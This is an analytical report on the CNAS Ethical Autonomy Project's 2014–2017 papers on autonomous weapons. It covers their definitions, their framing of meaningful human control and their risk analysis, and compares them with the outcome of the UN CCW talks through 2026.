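# The CNAS Ethical Autonomy Project on Autonomous Weapons, 2014–2017, and the Outcome of the UN Talks

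## The project and the convention it wrote for

The Ethical Autonomy Project was a research program that the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, ran from 2014 to 2017. It dealt with autonomous weapons, meaning weapon systems that, once activated, select and engage targets that no human has specifically chosen. Much of what it published was for diplomats. The members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts particular weapons, began discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva in May 2014, and CNAS published several of the project's papers in the days before a meeting there. The talks have continued for nine years since the project ended. Their latest milestone, the treaty's Seventh Review Conference, ended on 21 November 2026, so the papers can now be compared with a fairly long record.

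### Who wrote the papers, and who paid

CNAS works on national security and defense policy and is close to government. According to the MacArthur Foundation, which paid for the project, CNAS's leaders had held, or went on to hold, prominent posts in the Defense and State Departments, the White House, the CIA, Congress and the private sector. The grant was a modest $100,000 over two years, starting in 2014. The foundation expected the work to "inform and shape the debate" about what autonomous weapons are and why anyone might develop them.

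CNAS said on its project page that the goal was to give governments, campaigners, scholars and armed forces some help with "the challenging issues of autonomy in future weapons." It wanted to balance ethics, strategic stability, technological opportunity and "future warfighting needs," the last of which a campaign group would not have listed. But CNAS takes no institutional positions, and the views in the papers are those of the people who signed them.

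Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz wrote most of the project's papers. Scharre was a fellow at CNAS and directed its 20YY Warfare Initiative, a program on the future of war. Horowitz was an associate professor of political science at the University of Pennsylvania and an adjunct senior fellow at CNAS. Kelley Sayler, a research associate at CNAS, co-wrote the shorter papers for delegates with them.

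Scharre worked in the Office of the Secretary of Defense from 2008 to 2013, according to *Paul Scharre*, his author page on the law and policy website Just Security. There he led the working group that drafted the Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapons, according to *Paul Scharre* (2023), a biography from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC).

That policy, the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), required weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators could exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." Ordinary approval was enough for semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that a human has chosen; for human-supervised weapons that defended crewed bases and vehicles and did not target people; and for non-lethal measures such as electronic attack on equipment. Anything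 else needed the consent of two under secretaries of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, before development and again before fielding.

It was the first policy on fully autonomous weapons that any country had announced, as Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) pointed out. It banned no category of weapon outright. Another version of the same analysis, *Review of US Policy on Killer Robots* (2013), made this complaint, though it also credited the directive with keeping fully autonomous systems non-lethal for up to ten years unless senior officials waived the rule. That reading is generous. The only ten-year term in the directive is an expiry date, November 2022, in case nobody renewed it, and the route to approving a lethal system was open from the first day. (The Pentagon replaced the text in January 2023.)

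On its project page, CNAS says that few states had any guidelines for autonomy in weapons and calls the United States a "notable exception." Scharre had helped write the U.S. guidelines.

### The publications

The main publications, in order, were these:

- November 2014: in a two-page brief for delegates, Horowitz, Scharre and Sayler (2014), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems at the United Nations*, urged states to renew the mandate for talks and to go deeper into technical questions the following spring.
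- February 2015: Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, proposed definitions and surveyed how existing weapons use automation, with an appendix of defensive systems and the countries that operate them.
- March 2015: Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, took a phrase that the campaign group Article 36 had introduced in 2013 and split it into three components.
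- April 2015: Scharre, Horowitz and Sayler (2015), in *Autonomous Weapons at the UN*, condensed the two working papers into four pages of questions and answers, and added a warning about crises in which autonomous systems interact.
- February 2016: Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, set law and ethics aside and asked what happens when such a weapon fails. His worst case was a whole class of weapons with the same fault, all attacking the wrong targets at once.
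- April 2016: four days before that year's Geneva meeting, CNAS (2016) released a briefing and an infographic by Scharre and Sayler on autonomy in current and future weapons and the prospects for human control.
- November 2017: Scharre (2017), in *Remarks by Paul Scharre to the United Nations Group of Governmental Experts*, asked delegates which decisions in war people would still want humans to make if they had every technology they could imagine.

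CNAS staff also spoke at the meetings in between. Scharre gave a presentation in April 2015, and CNAS delivered statements that month and in April 2016.

Both working papers of 2015 promised a final report late that year, but it seems never to have appeared. The February 2016 study is the project's longest publication and the closest to the promised date, but Scharre wrote it as a paper on safety alone, and it lists only the three papers of 2015 as companion publications. CNAS maintained its project page at least into 2017 and lists no final report there either. Scharre (2018), in *Army of None*, covered much of the same ground at book length, but CNAS did not present the book as the project's report. So no single document brings together the authors' findings and what they expected to happen, and their expectations are scattered through papers written for other purposes.

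### How the convention works

The CCW is a framework treaty. Its main text holds general provisions, while separate protocols restrict specific weapons, and each protocol binds only the states that accept it. *Stopping 'Killer Robots'* (Sauer 2016), a survey of the talks by a political scientist who favored a ban, reports that the convention had 123 parties in October 2016. For supporters of a ban, the most important precedent was Protocol IV, on blinding lasers, because it outlawed a weapon preventively. A rule on autonomous weapons could take the same form.

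The parties decide by consensus, which in practice means that a decision passes only if no party objects. The rule applies to adopting a new protocol, but also to the wording of a report or permission to hold another week of talks. The argument for the rule is that any decision that passes has the support of the major military powers, and that a ban without them would leave out the countries most able to build the weapons.

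The convention's record is the argument against working through it. Protocol II, on landmines, fell so far short of what humanitarian groups wanted that Canada and other governments negotiated the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 outside the convention. In 2008 a group of states also agreed outside the CCW to ban cluster munitions, and the CCW's own effort on them collapsed in 2011. The United States, Russia and China have joined neither treaty. Sauer reported that the CCW had a reputation as "a place where good ideas go to die a slow death," although he also thought that autonomous weapons had moved up its agenda unusually quickly.

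For the first three years, the talks were informal meetings of experts, held in May 2014, April 2015 and April 2016. At these meetings, delegates exchange views and listen to invited specialists. The delegates may recommend a next step but do not negotiate, and the meetings end unless the parties agree to continue them. The November 2014 brief therefore made only one recommendation, that the parties agree to continue the meetings.

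At the first meeting, "meaningful human control" emerged as a major theme. A year later, according to CNAS's *Statement to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015), many countries supported the idea, others wanted to explore it further, and a third group found it vague and unhelpful. Governments were mostly wary of the weapons themselves. By Sauer's count, 14 countries had called for a preventive ban between 2013 and October 2016, only Israel and the United States had argued that autonomous weapons might have benefits, and no country had vigorously defended building them. The lack of a vigorous defense is weaker evidence of wariness than it seems, since a government that wants to keep its options open has little reason to speak up for the weapons at an informal meeting.

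A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) is more formal. It is a body of the convention, open to all parties, and despite the name its members are government delegations. The parties set its mandate, which determines how much it can do, and it adopts its conclusions by consensus. Sauer wanted a mandate to prepare the basis for new international law, preferably a ban, but in 2016 states agreed to a group to "further explore the issue," as CNAS described it. Scharre addressed the group in Geneva in November 2017, and it has been the main forum for the subject since.

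### The campaign for a ban

Much of the pressure on these meetings came from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organizations that Human Rights Watch coordinated. Human Rights Watch and a human rights clinic at Harvard Law School had published *Losing Humanity*, a report against such weapons, in November 2012, two days before the Pentagon issued its directive. Scharre and Horowitz counted 54 organizations in the Campaign in early 2015. By October 2016 it had more than 61, in 26 countries, including Amnesty International, Article 36 and the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a network of academics for which Sauer had also written.

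The Campaign demanded a legally binding ban on developing, producing and using autonomous weapons, by which it meant, in the wording of Human Rights Watch's *Making the Case* (2016), weapons that would select and engage targets "without meaningful human control over individual attacks." The ban was to be pre-emptive, taking effect before armies had the weapons. Sauer reasoned that if nobody yet owns a weapon, a ban that states can verify takes nothing away from anyone and prevents an arms race.

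He acknowledged the difficulties. Autonomy has far more military value than blinding lasers ever had, so the ban on those lasers is a limited precedent. Much of the underlying research is civilian. Verification may be the worst problem, because the only difference between a weapon that needs human approval and one that does not could be a software setting that no inspector can see from outside.

CNAS objected on other grounds. Its *Statement at United Nations CCW Expert Meeting on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016) argued that a ban based on the technology of the day would make little sense if the technology improved. Sensors that help a self-driving car avoid pedestrians might one day help a weapon avoid civilians. This is a fair reply to anyone who wants a ban because machines cannot yet tell a civilian from a soldier, but it does not address the view, which Sauer also reported, that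 leaving the decision to kill to a machine is wrong however well the machine performs.

### Reading policy papers as forecasts

None of the CNAS papers was meant as a forecast. They contain no probabilities and hardly any dates, so a reader cannot score them as one would a weather forecaster, by checking whether it rained on about 70 percent of the days with a 70 percent forecast. A reader can still ask what would count against each statement, and the answer depends on whether the statement is a prediction, a recommendation or an assumption.

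In February 2015 Scharre and Horowitz predicted that the most likely near-term autonomous weapons would resemble loitering munitions, which search a wide area for a class of target and strike what they find. Although "near-term" is imprecise, readers can check the prediction against which weapons came first.

A recommendation can't be tested the way a prediction can, because it is about what somebody ought to do. The April 2015 primer advised states to follow their discussions with a closer look at strategic stability, perhaps in a working group. If states ignored this advice, the authors failed to persuade them, which is different from making a wrong prediction. Setting up a working group would not have proved the advice good.

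In the 2016 study of risk, Scharre "simply assumes" that lawful use of autonomous weapons is feasible, at least in isolated situations, so that he can address another question. He called the broader premise, that the weapons can comply with the laws of war under most conditions, contestable. He offered some support for the narrower one, saying that an attack on military vehicles with no civilians present, or an attack undersea, could probably have been lawful already. If the assumption had proved false, his analysis would have lost its starting point, but he would not have made a bad forecast.

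Many sentences in the papers don't fit neatly into any of these because they use "could" or "may." For example, the primer's warning that autonomous systems could interact in a crisis and cause an escalation nobody wanted is compatible with any outcome, even if no such escalation ever happens. The authors deserve credit for the warning if they described the mechanism correctly, but if an escalation does occur, it will be easy in hindsight to credit them wrongly with having predicted it.

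## What counts as an autonomous weapon, and which ones were expected

The prediction about loitering munitions is unclear without a definition of an autonomous weapon, and in early 2015 no definition had general support. Scharre and Horowitz complained that campaigners wanted a ban before anyone had settled what it would cover. People used "autonomous" for machines as different as a robot vacuum cleaner and the Terminator. Some writers ranked machines by "levels of autonomy," but their levels rarely matched, and in 2012 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, gave up on levels.

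### Who chooses the target

Scharre and Horowitz replaced the levels with three dimensions. The first is the relationship between human and machine. The machine may stop and wait for approval, run while a human watches and can step in, or run with no human able to step in. The second is the machine's complexity, which ranges from a tripwire or a toaster to a robot that has taught itself to walk, whose behavior nobody could predict by reading its code. The third is the task the machine has taken over from a person.

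A system can score high on one dimension of autonomy and low on another. A land mine and a toaster both work unsupervised and use simple mechanical switches, but the mine's task is to kill people. A self-driving car steers itself, but the passenger still picks the destination. So calling a machine "autonomous" means little without specifying the task.

Weapons automate many tasks. Radar computers find and track targets, missiles steer themselves, and fuzes time the explosion. Scharre and Horowitz thought the most important task was choosing the specific target. Their classification doesn't depend on how sophisticated the weapon is. A missile with excellent image recognition is semi-autonomous if it uses that ability only to find the tank its operator picked, while a crude weapon that attacks any radar it detects is autonomous. They suggested "self-targeted" and "human-targeted" as clearer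 names, but people kept using the old terms.

Their formal definitions depend on this choice and on the weapon's intended use. An autonomous weapon "is intended to select and engage targets" that no human has specifically decided on, while a semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that a human has decided on. A human-supervised autonomous weapon also has an operator who can monitor and halt it. The definitions use the word "decide" only for people, to avoid questions about machine intelligence and free will.

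| Human role | What happens | Examples in 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| In the loop (semi-autonomous) | A human decides on the specific target or group of targets | Homing torpedoes and missiles, GPS-guided bombs |
| On the loop (human-supervised autonomous) | The weapon selects targets, and a human can watch and halt it | Aegis and Patriot air defenses, the Goalkeeper ship gun |
| Out of the loop (fully autonomous) | The weapon selects targets, and no human can watch and halt it | The Harpy loitering munition, the PMK-2 torpedo mine |

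### Two ways to attack a radar

The American HARM missile and the Israeli Harpy both destroy enemy radars. The HARM can reach a radar up to 90 kilometers away and flies faster than 1,200 kilometers per hour, so it is in the air for about four and a half minutes. The Harpy can fly 500 kilometers at no more than 185 kilometers per hour, which takes at least 2.7 hours, or 36 times as long.

A crew firing a HARM has to know about a particular radar first, because the missile would run out of fuel before it could search for one. A Harpy crew needs to know only that there are probably radars somewhere in the area. The Harpy flies a search pattern and dives into a radar that fits its criteria. Its sensor need not be any better than the HARM's. Scharre and Horowitz argue that the extra hours and wider area change the human's decision from attacking a particular target to attacking a class of targets.

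Rebecca Crootof, a legal scholar, and Mark Gubrud, a physicist, objected that this line leaves out weapons that already select targets. Some homing missiles, for example, lock on only after launch. They fly to a point, switch on a seeker and attack something that matches their parameters, and by then the pilot may be unable to call them back. Such a missile is naturally described as selecting its target.

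Scharre and Horowitz replied that if having a seeker counts as selecting a target, autonomous weapons are almost 75 years old and "this entire discussion is a lot of fuss for nothing." They pointed to the German Wren torpedo of the Second World War. U-boat crews fired it at a ship they had already found, rather than launching it into the open ocean to look for one. After 400 meters, the torpedo began homing in on the sound of the propeller.

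The "fuss for nothing" argument is weak. Crootof called her article *The Killer Robots Are Here*, so she had already accepted the conclusion meant to embarrass her, and weapons already in use can need rules too. The torpedo is a better argument, because somebody had chosen the ship. But it makes the category depend on how a crew uses the weapon. With a missile that locks on after launch, as the paper acknowledges, only the pilot's tactics and procedures ensure that nothing else is in view when the seeker turns on. The distinction is also one of degree, and a missile that falls between four and a half minutes and 2.7 hours could be hard to classify.

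### What the authors expected in 2015

Scharre and Horowitz wrote that autonomous weapons "generally do not exist today." That claim was partly a premise of their definition, not just a finding. They argued that any definition covering wide swathes of existing weapons was almost certainly wrong, so they could hardly have found many autonomous weapons under the one they chose.

There were exceptions. At least 30 countries had defensive systems with a human-supervised autonomous mode, for use when rockets or missiles arrive too fast for anyone to approve each shot. All of these systems protected bases, ships or vehicles with people in them. They fired at objects, not people, though reports conflicted about a South Korean sentry robot that targets people. Their crews were close enough to disable them by hand. The count is slightly generous because it includes countries with a system still in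 development, such as South Africa, whose only entry in the appendix is a vehicle-protection system due in 2015. Still, even 25 countries would have been enough to show that supervised autonomy was ordinary.

Fully autonomous weapons were much rarer. The Harpy was the only operational loitering munition CNAS could find. Israel had sold it to Turkey, South Korea, India and China, and China had allegedly copied it. Russia and China had the PMK-2, a sea mine that releases a homing torpedo when a ship passes. The United States fielded a loitering anti-ship missile in the 1980s and withdrew it in the 1990s. It never deployed two later experimental designs, one for attacking tanks and one for attacking radars.

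The CNAS project named wide-area loitering munitions as the most likely autonomous weapons in the near term. This was a sensible forecast but not a bold one, because such weapons already existed. The project used "loitering munition" narrowly, to mean a weapon launched without a particular target. That excluded the Switchblade, a small exploding drone that U.S. troops already had, because its operator picks the target on a video screen. Most people now call the Switchblade a loitering munition too, which makes the forecast look better than it was.

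### Why Scharre expected larger accidents

In February 2016 Scharre examined how autonomous weapons fail. He reasoned that an operator controls an autonomous machine by predicting what it will do and correcting it when the prediction is wrong. If nobody can correct the machine during its mission, control depends entirely on the prediction. He defined a weapon's damage potential as the harm it can do before somebody regains control. This depends on its task, surroundings, speed, ammunition and reach, and on how long correction takes.

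He compared four anti-radar weapons, two real and two imaginary, and supposed that all of them had the same fault and mistook friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars:

- A faulty HARM can hit only what happens to be in its small field of view during a short flight. The crew can then stop firing HARMs.
- A faulty Harpy has more than two and a half hours to find a wrong target, and the crew may not be able to recall it. But it destroys itself in the attack, so it makes one mistake at most.
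- An imaginary drone that asks a human before each shot might fire one missile wrongly. The controller could then refuse the next request.
- An imaginary drone that does not ask could keep attacking wrong targets until it ran out of missiles, perhaps over 8 to 24 hours and thousands of miles.

The fault is identical in each case, and only the consequences differ.

Next he argued that faults are unavoidable, relying on the sociologist Charles Perrow's "normal accident" theory. It holds that accidents are inevitable in the long run in systems that are complex and so tightly coupled that one failure sets off the next before anyone can react. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a leaky seal led to a chain of failures within 13 seconds. The operators took eight minutes to discover that one crucial valve was closed and two hours and 20 minutes to discover that another was stuck open.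 Software also has unavoidable faults. Very rigorous testing can reduce errors to between 0.1 and 0.5 per 1,000 lines of code, but the F-35 fighter has over 20 million lines, so at that rate it would still have 2,000 to 10,000 errors.

War makes this worse because an enemy will try to cause failures by hacking the weapon, feeding it false data or exploiting its predictable behavior. Opposing systems can also interact in ways that neither side planned. Scharre's example was the stock market "flash crash" of May 2010, when the Dow Jones index lost nearly 10 percent in minutes and automated trading at least deepened the fall. Exchanges now halt trading when prices drop too fast, but nobody can halt a war that way.

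Scharre expected accidents on a larger scale than with human-chosen targets because identical weapons running identical software could all fail in the same way at the same time. People make mistakes too, but thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make the same one at once. He called the result "mass fratricide," with large numbers of weapons attacking their own side.

His main military evidence came from the Patriot, an American air defense system that shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On March 24, a Patriot's computer misidentified a British Tornado as an anti-radar missile. The electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft, which was known to perform poorly, failed to correct the error. A human operator then approved the shot, which killed the Tornado's crew. On April 2, another Patriot falsely detected a ballistic missile, probably because of electromagnetic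 interference. The operator brought the battery to "ready," either not knowing or forgetting that it was in automatic-fire mode. It fired immediately, hitting a U.S. Navy F/A-18 and killing the pilot. Army investigators never worked out why the missile hit that aircraft.

These were two of only 11 Patriot engagements in the campaign, or 18 percent. But with 60 batteries deployed and 41,000 coalition sorties, Patriots could have encountered friendly aircraft millions of times, so the failure rate per encounter was tiny. This is why Scharre distrusted reassuring test results. A weapon that wrongly attacks a friendly aircraft only once in 10,000 encounters would still do so about 100 times in a million.

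The Patriot cases are good evidence that such accidents happen, but weaker evidence about their scale. In the Tornado case, a human in the loop approved the mistake. Scharre answered that the operators stopped one error from becoming many, and that a Patriot nobody could halt might have kept firing. This is plausible but counterfactual. He also conceded that an autonomous weapon might fail less often than a human-controlled one, so a general could accept his whole argument and still choose the autonomous weapon if its failures were rare enough to make up for their size.

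Scharre preferred to combine automation with human control. He praised C-RAM, an American system that shoots down rockets and mortar rounds. Its software marks off zones around friendly aircraft where it may not fire, and a human confirms each target. He doubted that armies would need fully autonomous weapons for attack, because a controller in a nearby vehicle could often keep a short-range link even under jamming. He also thought the military value of fully autonomous weapons against people was "questionable, at best."

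### What armies have used since

Loitering munitions, broadly defined, have spread widely. Azerbaijan used the Harop, a successor to the Harpy, against Armenian forces in 2020, and Russia has used the Lancet heavily in Ukraine. But with both weapons, an operator normally watches a video feed and picks the target. That makes them semi-autonomous under the CNAS definition, so the spread of such weapons does little to confirm the prediction.

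The best-known possible case of an autonomous weapon being used in combat comes from Libya. In March 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that forces allied with the government in Tripoli had used drones and loitering munitions, including the Turkish Kargu-2, against retreating troops in 2020. The panel called the Kargu-2 a lethal autonomous weapon and said that such weapons could attack without a data link to an operator. It did not establish that a Kargu-2 had chosen a target by itself on any particular occasion, or that one had killed anybody, though news outlets announced the first killing by an autonomous robot. STM, the manufacturer, said that the drone cannot attack unless an operator presses a button. STM had an interest in saying so, and it is still not known whether a Kargu-2 attacked autonomously in Libya.

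In Ukraine, jamming has pushed both sides toward more autonomy, a pressure Scharre had identified. Commonly, a pilot marks a target on the screen and software steers the drone over the last stretch, even if the link fails, so here too a human has chosen the target. Kateryna Bondar (2025), in a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reported that autonomous navigation raised the share of successful attacks from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. She described full autonomy as still a goal. Armies have also turned to drones controlled through a trailing fiber-optic cable, which jammers cannot cut off, so Scharre was right that a human can stay in control without radio contact.

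Ukraine's military intelligence agency provided better evidence for the prediction in June 2025, when it said that a Russian attack drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets on its own using an onboard AI computer. If so, the V2U is an autonomous weapon in the CNAS sense and closely matches the prediction. But the claim comes from Russia's enemy, and it is about what the drone can do. It is much less clear how often Russia has let the drone choose its own targets.

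Some of the most controversial uses of AI fall outside the definition. Israel has reportedly used AI systems in Gaza to inform its targeting decisions. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, pointed out that the draft UN characterization would not cover such decision-support systems. The CNAS definition would not cover them either, as long as a human decides on each target, even if that human mostly accepts the computer's proposals. Scharre had described the same overreliance on computers in the Patriot crews, whom the Army criticized for "trusting the system without question," but he treated it as a problem of training and culture.

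There is no publicly documented case of the mass failure that Scharre feared. This is only weak evidence against his concern, because few armies admit to using fully autonomous weapons and they have little reason to publish their failures. The weapons that have spread are also mostly single-use, like the Harpy, so each can make only one mistake. His worst case requires either many of them in the air at once or a drone that carries many missiles and fires without human approval, and neither is known to be in routine use.

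### The wording states adopted in 2026

Governments were slow to agree on what they were discussing. ASIL Insights (2025) reported that international law had no consensus definition, and Liu (2025), in *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, still listed the definition among the main disagreements in October 2025. Single words were also contentious. Acheson (2026) reported in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that the chair of the talks had restored "identify" alongside "select and engage" and removed text defining "lethal." A few observers worried that "identify" would narrow the category, because a weapon would then have to do three things by itself instead of two.

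On September 4, 2026, the Group of Governmental Experts settled on wording to describe a lethal autonomous weapon system, as part of its draft elements for a future instrument. Under this wording, such a system consists of technological components and at least one weapon, "operating together." It must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target," with loss of life as the result, "without intervention by a human being operating the system." Legal scholar Aurel Sari quotes and criticizes this wording in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). In August, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) had called the draft version "workable and principled."

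The states' wording is closer to the Pentagon's 2012 directive than to the CNAS definition because it returns to what a weapon can do without human intervention. The directive covered weapons that "can" select and engage targets without further human intervention. In the CNAS definition, Scharre and Horowitz had replaced "can" with "is intended to" and asked whether a human had decided on the specific target.

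The difference hardly matters for the Harpy, provided that the attack kills someone, because nobody intervenes between its launch and its dive. The December draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025) stated explicitly that a system still counts if a human operator has set the parameters of its targets. The difference matters a good deal for the HARM, which the CNAS definition clearly excludes because the crew chose the radar. Its status under the 2026 formula depends on whether homing in on a radar counts as "selecting" it, a question Crootof and Gubrud had argued about with CNAS eleven years earlier. The supervised defenses of the 30 countries are also harder to classify. They can fire without intervention, but an operator could intervene, and many of them mainly shoot at missiles, which carry no people.

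Sari's main concern is how much of a military network the formula covers. Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated," which he reads as limiting the system to parts the weapon needs in order to work. Scharre and Horowitz had set a similar limit in 2015, counting only elements necessary for an engagement. The chair of the talks said that the new wording, "operating together," means much the same, but Sari doubts it. In a network where any of several sensors might supply the data for a strike, each could count as part of an autonomous weapon merely because it could contribute. States might then have to review those sensors as weapons under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, and it isn't clear that they meant to agree to that.

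## Meaningful human control: the 2015 definition and the words states adopted

In a 2013 report on the United Kingdom's policy, the British campaign group Article 36 used the phrase "meaningful human control" for what people must still do when they use an autonomous weapon. Other campaigners and some governments soon took up the phrase without agreeing on a definition. In their March 2015 primer, Horowitz and Scharre feared that it would become "an empty platitude" or that states would build bad policy on it.

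### Existing law or a new principle

People used "meaningful human control" to mean two different things. Some saw it as a guide for designing and using weapons so that armies can obey the existing laws of war, which are the same whether a soldier or a machine picks the target. Others took what Horowitz and Scharre called a "maximalist" position, in which a weapon could satisfy every existing rule and still be illegal if no human meaningfully controlled it. Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, argued that the law had always contained this requirement, but that nobody had needed to state it while all force required direct human control.

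Horowitz and Scharre officially took neither side, but they leaned toward existing law. They wrote that the concept should focus on helping armies comply with international law. Under their definition, an operator knows enough if he or she can ensure that the attack is lawful. This does little to address the objection that killing by a machine is wrong even when it is lawful.

The primer lists three concerns from the maximalists' writings about what existing law leaves out. The main one was an "accountability gap." A weapon that obeys the law when it works could malfunction and hit the wrong targets. The people who designed, tested and launched it did not choose those targets, so perhaps nobody is accountable for the deaths. The primer cites the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 as a real example, though the downing of the British Tornado is an odd fit because an operator approved that shot.

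Another concern was moral responsibility. Machines are not moral agents, and weighing civilian deaths against a military gain is a moral judgment as well as a legal one. Some writers want humans to make such judgments even if a machine could make them lawfully. The remaining concern was controllability. Armies generally don't want weapons they can't control, but some will accept more risk than others, especially if they fear falling behind a rival.

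Horowitz and Scharre thought that any useful definition had to address all three and must not rule out weapons that armies had long used without controversy. They argued that states would never adopt a definition that ruled out such weapons. They added that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots was worried mainly about future weapons, so a definition that condemned many old ones would miss whatever was new about autonomy.

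The practical point is hard to dispute, but the other makes existing practice the standard for what is acceptable. Armies used anti-personnel mines for decades before most governments banned them, and a definition drawn from military practice in 1960 would have allowed them.

### Three definitions

Article 36 and the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) had already listed requirements of their own.

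| | Article 36, 2013 | ICRAC, 2014 | Horowitz and Scharre, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the human must know | "Adequate" information about the target area, the reason for attacking an object, the mission and the likely effects | "Full contextual and situational awareness," including any change since the attack was planned | Enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that the action is lawful |
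| What the human must do | Start the attack by a positive action | Take an active mental part, with time to deliberate | Make an informed, conscious decision |
| Power to stop the attack | Not listed | A means of suspending or aborting it rapidly | Not required |
| Other requirements | Accountability for those who assess the information and carry out the attack | None | Design, testing and training that give operators effective control |

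Horowitz and Scharre preferred Article 36's "adequate" to ICRAC's "full." They pointed out that soldiers have lacked perfect, real-time knowledge of the target area since at least the invention of the catapult. ICRAC's standard also required the power to abort an attack, but only some modern weapons can change course or abort after launch. The standard would therefore arguably outlaw every weapon from the sling onward.

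This argument works against ICRAC's wording, which covers all weapons, but less well against the idea behind it. A rock is in the air for a few seconds, while a Harpy can search for hours. A rule could cover only weapons that search for a long time and require a way to stop them. Scharre himself gave the best argument for such a rule in 2016, when he argued that the harm a faulty weapon can do depends partly on how long it takes somebody to regain control.

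The primer also treats accountability differently from Article 36, which made it a requirement. Horowitz and Scharre expected it to follow once people made informed decisions, though a commander who knew enough to be held responsible may still never face a court. They conceded that working out how to ensure accountability in different situations would take more research.

### Testing the components

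The primer's clearest example of a failure of control is a person in a room who fires a weapon by pressing a button whenever a light comes on. The person fires every shot but knows nothing about the target or the consequences. The example matters more now than it did in 2015, because an analyst who approves a computer's proposed targets without checking them is in much the same position.

A fighter pilot who fires a missile at an aircraft beyond visual range meets the 2015 definition. The pilot may have only seconds to decide, all the information comes from sensors and processors, and a computer guides the missile. But the pilot combines that information with knowledge of the weapon and the wider situation, and judges whether the shot is lawful. The same pilot would probably not meet ICRAC's standard, for lack of time to deliberate.

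Supervised defensive systems also meet the definition, although nobody presses a button for each incoming rocket. When the crew does its job properly, people set the rules for when the system may fire, decide to switch it on, and watch it so that they can switch it off. The same model of weapon can therefore be under meaningful control at one time and not at another. For example, the Patriot operator who readied a battery without realizing that it was in automatic-fire mode did not make an informed decision.

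Horowitz and Scharre did not apply their components to a loitering munition, although it was the autonomous weapon they expected soonest. A crew might send one to search a wide area for enemy radars. The crew can consciously decide to launch it, and the army can have tested the seeker and trained the crew well, but the crew may not know enough about what the weapon will strike. It probably does over open sea, where any radar of the right type belongs to an enemy warship. Over a town, the crew can't judge how many civilians are near a radar that the weapon hasn't found yet, and what the crew knew at launch may be out of date two hours later.

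Aurel Sari argues in *Target Selection by AWS* (2026) that the legal duty to verify a target applies to the actual person or object attacked, so nobody can fully discharge it when activating the weapon. If he is right, then after the crew launches the weapon, either the machine must do some of the verifying or someone must check again.

Whether a loitering munition meets the definition therefore depends on the mission. The objection that the definition excludes too little is largely correct about types of weapon, but less so about how they are used. Many supporters of a ban had proposed meaningful human control because they believed that autonomous weapons were unlikely to achieve it. Under the primer's version, a well-tested autonomous weapon with a well-informed crew could. The definition does rule out the search over the town, the use of an untested weapon and the operator who presses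 the button without thinking. But a good lawyer could rule out most of these under existing law, so it is not clear how much the new phrase adds.

### Which decision counts

The primer leaves open the level at which people must exercise control. When a squad storms a building, a senior commander has set the rules of engagement, a local commander has authorized the mission, and each soldier has a fraction of a second to decide whether to shoot. All of them make meaningful decisions. Engineers also exercise a kind of control when they design a weapon so that armies can use it lawfully.

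Article 36 argued that humans must have control over each individual attack. One attack could include several targets, but control would stop being meaningful if a weapon carried out multiple attacks that each needed new consideration of the target and context. Horowitz and Scharre quoted this position and asked why control should apply at the level of the individual attack, but they didn't propose another level.

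The three components of the 2015 definition can't settle much until someone specifies whether the decision that counts is the launch or each strike. If it is the launch, a drone that carries a dozen missiles and chooses its own targets for a day could pass because of one informed decision that morning. If it is each strike, the drone fails, and so does a single-use munition that chooses its own radar target, because no human considers the particular radar it hits.

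CNAS told the Geneva meeting in April 2015 that Horowitz and Scharre's definition described how people controlled the weapons of the day, and that it was not saying whether the concept was useful or whether the CCW should adopt it. In Just Security's *Defining “Meaningful Human Control” Over Autonomous Weapons*, a short version of the primer, Horowitz and Scharre asked whether it was the right concept. In November 2017, Scharre told delegates that states had spoken of "meaningful, appropriate, or necessary" human judgment or control, and that the term mattered less than the reasons for involving humans. If states later chose different words, that would not refute anything he or Horowitz had predicted.

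### The words states accepted

In 2019 the parties to the convention chose different words, endorsing eleven guiding principles that were not legally binding. Under one, people must keep responsibility for decisions to use weapons, because accountability "cannot be transferred to machines." Under another, the interaction between humans and machines should ensure compliance with international law and could take various forms at various stages of a weapon's life. These principles address the fear of an accountability gap, but they don't specify what a responsible person has to know or which decision counts.

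The group's 2023 report was more practical, dealing with limits on targets and training for operators. Its November 2024 draft went further and would have barred systems that lacked "context-appropriate" human control and judgment, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In September 2025, delegates were still arguing about what that phrase meant, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025). "Context-appropriate" has the same weakness that Horowitz and Scharre saw in "meaningful," since it leaves open what is appropriate. But it allows for the range of situations they described, from a soldier in a doorway to a missile crew at sea.

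The phrase still appeared in the December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS. When Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, presented the adopted text in September 2026, he spoke of a requirement for "control and human judgment," according to an automatic transcript of the preparatory meeting, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Türkiye had used the same words before the adoption. Because "human" modifies only "judgment" in that order, a government could argue that the control need not be human, though this reading would be strained because the Chair said that the text also specifies how control and judgment are exercised.

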